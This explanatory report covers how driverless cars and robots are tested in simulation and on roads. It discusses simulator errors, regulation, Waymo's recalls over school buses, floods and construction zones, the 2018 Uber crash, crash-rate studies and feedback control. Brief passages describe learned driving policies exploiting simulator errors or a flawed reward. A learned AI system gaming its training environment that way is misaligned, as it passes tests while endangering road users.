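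Lambertenghi and colleagues looked at four types of measurement: sensor or perception software output, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two types, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Sensor and perception measurements were the most common, appearing in 107 studies, while 34 reported safety outcomes. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better evidence that they have not published.

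A simulated picture can look very much like a real one and still lead to a different test result. Common measures of image similarity average over a whole picture or a large set of pictures. A pedestrian 40 m away might fill about 40 by 12 pixels of a two-megapixel image, or 0.02% of it, so a simulator could draw the pedestrian badly and still score almost perfectly. Neural networks can also respond differently to two pictures that look alike to people.

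The driving system might also behave differently for reasons that have nothing to do with pictures. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. The simulated car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 7.5 m/s², so it needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 4.5 + 15 = 19.5 m

and stops half a metre short. If the real car's computer and brakes take 0.1 seconds longer, it needs 21 m and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. Perfect pictures would not have prevented this false confidence. With the pedestrian 40 m ahead, the car stops in time in both settings, and even crude pictures would give the right verdict if the software detected the pedestrian in them at once.

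To show that an image error matters, researchers therefore have to show that it changes the car's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a fail, or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 235 studies did this. They suggest that developers treat a simulated result as undecided if plausible simulator errors could reverse it, and use such cases to choose physical tests. In the braking example, developers would test the case with the pedestrian at 20 m on a track, but not the one at 40 m.

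### Disagreement between simulators

Developers can also run the same test in several simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which results for the same driver-assistance system differed between simulators and also differed from reality. The four-legged robots described earlier had a similar problem, even though their two simulators used the same physics engine.

If two simulators disagree about a test, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is harder to interpret because the simulators may share errors. Suppose each simulator misses 10% of real failures. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of failures. But if half of each simulator's misses come from something that both leave out, such as the delay in the brakes, both miss about 5%. Adding more simulators with the same omission cannot reduce the figure below 5%.

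Researchers have tried combining the predictions of several simulators and searching for failures that appear in more than one simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the benefits reported so far do not show that simulators that agree with each other will also agree with physical tests. One of these methods was checked against a digital copy of a small-scale vehicle, which is itself a simulation.

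### Reports from nine companies

Published experiments may not reflect how companies test their cars. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. Nearly all said they first test the software in a simulated world, then add the real computer hardware, and finally test a whole vehicle. They often return to an earlier stage when the software or the test scenarios change.

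The interviewees thought that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and the behaviour of real sensors take a lot of work to simulate. Some failures on real vehicles occurred so rarely that engineers could not reproduce them, and the interviewees knew of no general solution. They also had no reliable way to decide when their scenarios were complete and realistic enough.

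An engineer at a British company described a gap between the developers' own computers and the car. Models may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for the vehicle's computer, which has less memory and processing power. Engineers usually make a network smaller in one or more of three ways:

- Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer digits.
- Pruning removes connections that contribute little.
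- Distillation trains a smaller network to copy the outputs of a larger one.

Each method produces a network slightly different from the one that passed the earlier tests. Suppose a car brakes when a network's estimate that the road is blocked exceeds 0.500. If rounding lowers the estimate from 0.502 to 0.498, the car no longer brakes. Such differences may rarely matter, but testing the original network cannot reveal them. The interviewees described rerunning the simulated tests after these changes. Repeating the tests on the vehicle's own computer would also reveal delays that might not appear on a faster machine.

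The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how often. Only one person described the change in behaviour after conversion, and Song and colleagues give no measurement of its size. They recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, and relied on what people told them instead of observing tests or inspecting records. Even if the nine companies had been chosen at random, there would be a 5% chance that none of them had a problem that affects 28% of the industry. The researchers heard few new themes in the later interviews, but people from similar professional circles may overlook the same problems.

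### Combining simulated and real runs

Even a simulator with known errors can reduce the number of real runs needed to estimate an average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a statistical technique called control variates. It requires n real runs, a simulated copy of each, and k further scenes that exist only in simulation. Write F for a real measurement, such as the closest distance to another road user, and G for the simulated one. The estimate of the real average is

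(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where G′ is the result in a simulation-only scene and β sets how much weight the simulator gets.

Suppose the closest distance averages 4.4 m in 100 real runs and 5.0 m in their simulated copies. In 9,900 further simulated scenes, it averages 4.8 m, which suggests that the 100 real scenes were a little easier than usual. With β = 1, the estimate becomes 4.4 − 5.0 + 4.8 = 4.2 m. The simulator overestimates the distance by 0.6 m in the paired runs, but this error cancels out on average because the estimate subtracts one simulated average and adds the other.

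The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the simulated and real measurements. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

For the 100 paired runs and 9,900 simulated ones, a correlation of 0.8 between simulated and real measurements reduces the variance of the estimate to 37% of what the 100 real runs alone would give. This makes the estimate as precise as one from 273 real runs without a simulator. With a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only about 110 real runs. Luo and colleagues can increase the correlation by training a model to predict the real measurement from the simulated one and from features of the scene, but the paired runs used for training can't also count towards the estimate. They tested the method on driving data and on a walking robot, and report that it needed considerably fewer real samples.

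The GoMentum results give a rough idea of how far this method might reduce the number of real runs needed. Across the 23 runs, the correlation between the simulated and real verdicts was about 0.61. At that correlation, the reduction would be only about 37%, even with unlimited simulation. If the track percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, as in the calculation above, the correlation would be about 0.3 and the reduction less than 10%.

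For a representative estimate of how well simulated tests predict real ones, developers need to draw both the simulated and the real scenes from the mix the car will meet in use. They also need to remeasure the correlation between simulated and real results after retraining a policy in the same simulator, since the policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes and known types of failure need separate work. If a car fails once in 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that 100 real runs will include no failures. Without real failures to compare with the simulated ones, developers cannot tell whether the simulator predicts them. The method therefore does little to reduce the mileage needed to prove a very low death rate.

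### Rules on credible simulation

Regulators increasingly accept simulation as part of the evidence that a driverless car is safe, if the manufacturer can show why the results are credible. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Under the regulation, manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk, use validated virtual test environments and monitor their vehicles in service. The virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

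The UN has also drafted a global technical regulation, which is relevant to countries such as the United States. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the draft combines simulation with track and road tests, and relies on audited safety management instead of explicit performance figures. A proposal of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the pedestrian test, the document might state that the simulator was valid for a right turn on dry, level ground at low speed, and that nobody had compared it with reality on a slope.

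Lambertenghi and colleagues report that earlier UN guidelines on the credibility of simulation recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any conclusion about conditions outside that comparison. Newer guidance for the 2026 rules also covers credibility but, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, adds no obligations. UN delegates were still reviewing a revised version of this guidance in September 2026.

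The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, set out five properties for judging a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended assessment. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars and is separate from the EU, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure allows simulated cars to have perfect perception, so a good result does not show that the real car would detect a pedestrian in the rain.

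Officials are discussing whether virtual tests could replace some physical tests in UN rules. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop had yet to settle how to define levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainties, how large the safety margins should be, and what qualifications the authorities and test organisations would need.

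## What driverless taxi services have shown

A driverless taxi service exposes its software to far more real traffic than a test track can. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. By 2021 it had reported more than 20 million test miles on public roads and billions more in simulation. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about 2 million a week.

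Rare faults appear quickly at this scale. A test of 1 million miles has about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet driving 2 million miles a week will encounter it about once every five weeks. For comparison, all the companies with permits in California together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

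US manufacturers must file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if they have already fixed it. Waymo filed one in May 2025 for 1,212 cars, after at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo can usually carry out a recall by updating the cars' software remotely. Five more recalls followed between December 2025 and November 2026.

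| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending when filed |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy pending |
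| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November 2026 |

The first three vehicle counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. For the November recalls, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, while a report listed by The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, gives 3,871. The June filing also gives 3,871, so the reporter probably copied the number from there.

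### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars detected such buses and slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the way.

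Keeping clear of a bus is usually sensible, but a car beside a stopped school bus has to wait even if it is in the way. Waymo said that the fault appeared only with the August release, although the feature for giving way was older. The company knew of no collisions. It knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. A rate per stopped bus would be more informative, but calculating it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

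Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Their update stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting. All the affected cars had received it by 17 November.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

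In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, after finding that most of the reported incidents happened after the update was completed on 17 November 2025. The update clearly did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents. The fault had been on the road for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the following year contained roughly 37 school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update, and fleet growth would have raised that share. NHTSA is also trying to find out whether the later incidents had other causes.

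### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

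Slowing down reduces the harm from many hazards, but it does not stop a car from floating. A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. If it weighs 2,200 kg, has an underside of 9 m² and lets no water in, the necessary depth above the underside is

2,200 / (1,000 × 9) ≈ 0.24 m

The depth and current of the water mattered more than the car's speed, and a camera may see little of either from the surface.

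Waymo first narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are allowed to drive. The same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. To do this, the company has to predict where flooding will occur. In May, it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

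### Closed freeway lanes and construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that an engineering director said at the launch that construction and police activity could differ on freeways. The company had therefore anticipated both situations, but its cars still mishandled them.

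In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents might have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, because it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or for both reasons.

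In the second case, a car might leave its lane to avoid one danger and enter a more serious one. The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also increased the help available from remote staff. It resumed freeway service on 25 June.

More incidents followed in the autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles,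 but this was for cases in which the car detected a possible construction zone.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo must show that it has corrected the faults before the DMV will lift the ban. The company also suspended its freeway service in other states.

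The incidents tended to cluster, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same place. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck minutes apart. Seven human drivers would be less likely to misread the same row of cones, although they might follow one another. The usual formulas for failure rates assume independent trials, so they understate the uncertainty when one closure can cause a whole group of cars to fail.

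### Hand signals from police

The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The most detailed account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, is a second-hand report from a car enthusiasts' site. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

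A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. An order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the software has to remember the order as well as recognise the gesture. A test that kept the officer in view throughout would not reveal a failure to remember the order. On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to improve their response to manual directions.

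### The Uber crash of 2018

The NTSB traced an earlier failure much further into the software. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a marked crosswalk. The safety driver at the wheel was watching her phone.

According to the board's final report, published in 2019, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). It was then about 110 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in

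20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m

The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier movement when predicting where she would go. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along a neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact.

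The investigators found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The software could not assign such a person the goal of crossing the road, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when reclassifying it.

The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The crash is strong evidence that the design left out a common feature of the setting where the system was used, but it is not evidence that an optimiser had exploited a simulator.

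### What the Waymo filings leave open

Waymo's recall filings contain less information about causes. The company left the cause field blank in its filings on buses, floods and construction zones, although it described some mechanisms elsewhere. It did not mention simulation in any of the three.

The school-bus failures have several possible explanations. Waymo's simulator may have lacked suitable bus scenes, or it may have contained buses whose movements never triggered the new prediction. Engineers may have skipped the relevant tests after the August change, or run them and misjudged the results. Of these explanations, only the second involves a misleading simulation, and even that does not necessarily mean overfitting.

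To establish overfitting, an investigator would have to show that the software passed the scene in simulation because it relied on something in the simulation that was absent from the road. That would require the test records, the simulator and the software version involved. Extensive testing before release did not prevent these failures, whatever the reason. The incidents support the claim that interactions with people and other systems matter, since they involved buses, police officers, remote staff and road workers.

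### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Published comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. One of the most detailed is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and its mileage from the company. They calculated crash rates for human drivers from police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. They then adjusted these rates for where in each city the Waymo cars drove. They counted every crash that met a given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

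The team found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. The estimate for serious injuries is less certain because such crashes are much rarer. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

Later company figures cover more driving. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports more than 170 million miles and a thirteenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, consistent with the 92% reduction that Engadget quotes (1 / (1 − 0.92) = 12.5). By September 2026 Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction, according to Rivers.

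Insurance claims offer a different comparison because they depend on liability. In 2024 researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would have been expected to produce about 78 and 26 over the same distance in the same areas, based on Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims. Some of the claims against Waymo were still open, so the totals could change.

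Waymo employees helped write both studies, so independent replication would be useful, although outsiders can check the federal reports used in the crash study. An outside analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The falling rate does not show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

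Some of the comparisons depend on estimates of crashes that nobody reported. Police records miss many minor injuries, so Kusano and colleagues raised the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. If a company measured an 80% reduction against a rate corrected in this way, the reduction against the uncorrected rate would be

1 − 0.20 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 71%

The advantage would remain large. The correction matters less for serious injuries, which people seldom leave unreported.

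The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Comparing Waymo with that average can show whether replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober professional in a new car. The matching did not remove every difference in conditions either. Waymo withdraws its cars from some roads when flooding is likely, while many people keep using them.

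Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the mileage is still too small to settle whether they cause fewer deaths. The calculation for zero failures in an earlier section supports him. Even with no deaths in 170 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be

3 / (170 million) ≈ 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles

This is above the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. The study by Kusano and colleagues also ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three regions and before the August 2025 software release that affected school buses, so it does not measure how later software performed in either setting.

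### How both findings can be true

A driverless taxi service can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular situations, because rare situations contribute little to the average. The same arithmetic applied in the earlier example of familiar and novel cases.

Suppose a driverless car has serious crashes 92% less often than human drivers in ordinary driving, but ten times as often in construction zones, which make up 0.1% of its driving. If human drivers crash equally often in both settings, the car's overall rate is 0.999 × 0.08 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.09 times the human rate, or 91% lower. The car would have to crash about 920 times as often as human drivers in construction zones before its overall rate matched theirs.

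Most of Waymo's known failures also do not count as crashes. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. A car that passes a stopped bus when no child steps out does not appear in crash statistics. But 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If the incidents were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a collision in each would be about 24% (1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24).

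People and software also tend to fail for different reasons. Alcohol, sleepiness and phones cause many crashes by human drivers but don't affect Waymo's software. The software can still misread an arrangement of cones that most drivers would understand. A Waymo fleet can therefore prevent many ordinary crashes while causing a few that human drivers would usually avoid.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A city estimating total injuries needs the average, while road workers behind a row of cones need to know how often cars drive through it. Koopman and William Widen argued in 2024 that a good average alone is not enough, because a safe automated vehicle must also respect legal and ethical limits. California's DMV made a similar distinction when it barred Waymo from freeways but let the cars continue on surface streets.

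## Feedback control

Waymo learned about several of its faults by observing its cars on the road. Feedback control builds this kind of observation into the machine, which measures the result of an action and uses the error to correct the next one. Dobbe and colleagues name it first among the ways to deal with errors that remain after design, and cite a standard textbook, Åström and Murray (2008). *Feedback Systems* gives two early examples. James Watt's steam engines had a governor that closed the throttle when the engine ran too fast, which kept the speed roughly constant under different loads. In 1927 Harold Black designed a telephone amplifier that gave up some of its amplification so that its output hardly depended on the quality of its vacuum tubes.

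Both devices worked well with parts that nobody could describe exactly. In *Control Theory Tutorial*, Frank (2018) writes that models of how a system changes over time are almost always wrong in some way, and considers error correction by feedback the most powerful design method.

### Correcting for a wrong model

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled. Suppose a developer models a motor as a plant with a gain (output divided by command) of 1, but its real gain is 0.5. If the developer sends a fixed command equal to the desired speed, the motor reaches only half that speed.

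A feedback loop needs a few more terms:

- The reference r is the desired value.
- The measurement y is the sensor's reading of the output.
- The error is e = r − y.
- The controller is the rule that turns the error into a command u. The simplest is proportional control, u = Ke, where K is the controller gain.
- The loop gain L is the plant's gain g multiplied by K.

Once the motor has settled, and if the sensor is accurate, y = gK(r − y). Solving for the error gives

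r − y = r / (1 + L)

With K = 20 and g = 0.5, the loop gain L is 10 and the motor misses its target by 1/11, or 9.1%. If the model had been right, the motor would have missed by 1/21, or 4.8%. Halving the plant's gain therefore reduces the speed by only about 4.5%, from 95.2% to 90.9% of the target. For small changes in the plant, Åström and Murray show that feedback divides the relative error by 1 + L.

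Proportional control leaves some error because the command would be zero if the error were zero, and the motor would stop. Developers can add the model's fixed command to the proportional one, which halves the remaining error in this example. Integral control removes it by adding up past errors:

u(t) = K e(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(τ) dτ

If the loop settles, the command must be constant. The settled error must then be zero, because any other constant error would keep changing the integral, and with it the command. The proof doesn't depend on the plant's gain or require the plant to be linear.

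| Method | Miss if the plant's gain is 1 | Miss if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 0% | 50% |
| Proportional, K = 20 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Fixed command plus proportional | 0% | 4.5% |
| With integral action, once settled | 0% | 0% |

A simple integral controller starts with the model's command and adds the latest error to it once a second, and the motor responds before the next correction. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − g. With g = 0.5, the error falls from 50% to 25%, then to 12.5%, and is below 1% after six corrections.

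Feedback works only if the loop settles. With this controller, it settles for any real gain between 0 and 2. If the gain were 2.5, each correction would multiply the error by −1.5, and the speed would swing above and below the target by increasing amounts. If the gain were negative because someone had connected the motor backwards, every correction would make the error worse. The controller therefore tolerates a large mistake about the size of the motor's response, but no mistake about its direction.

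Åström and Murray simulated a car's cruise control with proportional and integral action. The car had to speed up from 25 to 30 m/s, and they varied its mass from 1,000 to 3,000 kg without changing the controller. It reached the new speed within about five seconds in each case. A developer could have designed this controller without knowing how many passengers the car would carry or what trailer it would tow.

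### Delay

A policy acts on old information, because cameras, computers and motors all take time. Suppose a car is some distance e from the centre of its lane, and its controller moves it back at a sideways speed of K times that distance. The car's position adds up these movements over time, so engineers call it an integrating plant. With a total delay of d seconds, the distance changes at the rate

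de/dt = −K e(t − d)

Without delay, any positive K brings the car back to the centre. With delay, the car may still be correcting an offset that it has already removed. To find the limit, suppose that the car swings from side to side without the swings growing or shrinking, so that e = sin(ωt). The equation becomes

ω cos(ωt) = −K sin(ωt − ωd)

At the lowest frequency for which this holds, ωd = π/2 and K = ω. The loop is therefore stable only if

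Kd < π/2

With a half-second delay, the car settles only if K is below about 3.14 per second. At that limit, it would keep swinging from side to side, completing a cycle every two seconds.

| K (per second) | Kd | Size of each swing relative to the previous one on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.0 | about 22% |
| 3.14 | 1.57 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.0 | about 190% |

A simulator that leaves out the delay can therefore lead an optimiser to a dangerous policy. In such a simulator, K = 4 returns the car to the centre faster than K = 1, so it would earn a higher score. On the road, with a half-second delay, the same policy would soon steer the car out of its lane.

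### Unmodelled dynamics and saturation

Much smaller delays can matter if the gain is high. Åström and Murray compare two plants that respond almost identically to a fixed command when tested without feedback. The first has a time constant of one second, meaning that it covers about 63% of the distance to its final value in the first second. The second has the same time constant plus two further lags of 25 milliseconds each. With feedback and a loop gain of 100, the first plant settles within a few hundredths of a second, but the second is unstable. The second plant's equations give a maximum stable loop gain of about 84.

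A high loop gain therefore makes the system less sensitive to errors in the plant's gain but more sensitive to details the model leaves out, such as a short lag. The cruise controller has a modest gain and can tolerate large errors. Åström and Murray calculate that, at the most sensitive frequency, the car's response could differ from the model's by up to 87% without making the loop unstable. The calculation assumes that the difference between the car and the model is itself stable, and it does not show whether the ride would be comfortable.

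These calculations are for linear models, in which doubling the command doubles the response. Real machines are nonlinear, but according to *Nonlinearity*, another chapter of Frank's book, a real feedback system often behaves much like its linear model if the model captures the essentials. A common exception is saturation, when a component reaches a physical limit, such as a motor's maximum speed or a fully open throttle. If the motor in the first example accepts commands only up to 1.5 times the desired speed, then with a gain of 0.5 no controller can get it above 75% of the target.

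Saturation can also cause trouble after the machine has recovered. In another of Åström and Murray's simulations, the car slows down on a hill so steep that even full throttle restores its speed only gradually. The integral keeps growing while the car is too slow, so when the car reaches its target speed again about 25 seconds later, the accumulated error still holds the throttle fully open and the car overshoots. Engineers call this windup. They can prevent it by reducing the integral whenever the command exceeds what the throttle can deliver, which removed the overshoot in the simulation.

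The limit can change during use, as with the robot whose half-empty battery leaves it too little power to jump. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the battery's temperature and age affect its voltage, and therefore the greatest force the motors can produce.

### Wrong measurements and wrong targets

Feedback reduces the measured error, which may differ from the real one. Suppose a speed sensor reads 5% too low and the driver sets the cruise control to 100 km/h. Integral action raises the speed until the sensor shows 100 km/h, but the car is then travelling at 100/0.95 ≈ 105 km/h. A higher gain would not help, because the measured error is already zero.

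A controller responds to random sensor noise as if the plant had moved. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, lists limiting this noise as a basic requirement, alongside reducing disturbances, tolerating changes in the plant and following commands. These requirements conflict because a high gain reduces disturbances but also amplifies noise.

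Feedback can't correct a wrong reference either. In the CARLA road test, the reward favoured a straight line that ran over a curb, and a better steering controller would have followed that line more accurately. Similarly, if a car's software plans to clear the way for a school bus when it should wait for it, excellent control of speed and steering only makes the car follow the wrong plan more precisely.

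Feedback also acts late, because an error must occur before the controller can correct it. Åström and Murray therefore recommend combining it with feedforward, which measures a disturbance and responds before it takes effect. For example, a car could open its throttle when a map shows a hill ahead. But feedforward needs a good model, so it brings back part of the problem that feedback was meant to solve. Neither method helps the car avoid a pedestrian it has not detected.

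### Policies that adapt while running

The controllers above use a fixed rule, but an adaptive controller estimates the current conditions and changes its rule to suit them. In the motor example, it could divide the measured speed by the command, find that the gain is 0.5, and double the command. Learned policies with memory can do something similar.

In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues described a method called rapid motor adaptation for four-legged robots. They trained it entirely in simulation, in two stages:

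1. A policy learns to walk under randomly varied conditions, including friction, the weight on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. It receives a short numerical summary of these conditions, which only the simulator can provide.
2. A second network learns to estimate that summary from the robot's movements and commands over the last half second.

On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate about ten times a second while the policy sets the positions of the legs a hundred times a second. If the robot steps onto a slippery surface, its legs respond to commands differently than usual, so the estimate changes and the policy adjusts how the robot walks.

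In simulated tests, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained on the same variety of conditions without estimating them. A policy that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%, so the estimate provided most of the benefit of knowing them. The real robot, a Unitree A1, crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down steps on a hiking trail. It also carried 12 kg, about its own weight, although the loads in the training simulations reached only 6 kg.

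In *RAPTOR* (2025), Jonas Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies for 1,000 different simulated quadcopters, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network's memory lets it adjust to the aircraft it is flying. Without retraining, it flew ten real quadcopters that weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg and had different motors, frames and propellers. The team also tested it in wind and poked the aircraft in flight.

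*LocoFormer* (2025), by Min Liu and colleagues, controls legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training data, including robots with extra weight or failed motors. Its memory extends over several attempts, so a robot that falls at first may walk better on the next try. This is useful for a robot that can get up after a fall, but a car has to adjust to a slippery road without crashing first.

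For one class of missing information, these results count against the strong reading of Dobbe and colleagues' argument. Developers did not need to know the friction or the load in advance, because the robot could estimate them in use. But the simulated training still had to include differences of the same general kind. The car cannot detect a police officer's order to stop by estimating friction and motor strength.

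Different conditions can also produce the same recent movements. A car that accelerates at half the expected rate may have a weak motor or twice the expected mass. Both require more throttle, but only the extra mass lengthens the stopping distance when the brakes are at full force. If the car has not braked recently, its memory may lack the data to tell them apart. A car at 20 m/s also travels 10 m in half a second.

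Adaptation adds a second feedback loop, which can cause failures of its own. In 1967 an X-15 research aircraft came out of a spin and began to oscillate. Its adaptive controller kept the gain too high for the oscillation to die down, and the aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Developers can limit how far the estimate may change the policy's behaviour, or switch to a simpler backup controller when the adaptive one performs badly.

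### Monitoring and updates after release

Developers run a slower feedback loop when they monitor a system in use, report its failures, update it and test it again. The reference is an acceptable failure rate, the measurement is the rate they record, and the correction is an update or a restriction on where the system may operate.

Song and colleagues describe such a loop for driving software, based on interviews at nine companies. In it, engineers turn logs, failures, human interventions and new situations from the road into test scenarios, which they run on every later version. One interviewee expected over-the-air updates to make the loop faster. The researchers assembled the full scheme from what different interviewees told them, and nobody has yet evaluated it as a whole in a company.

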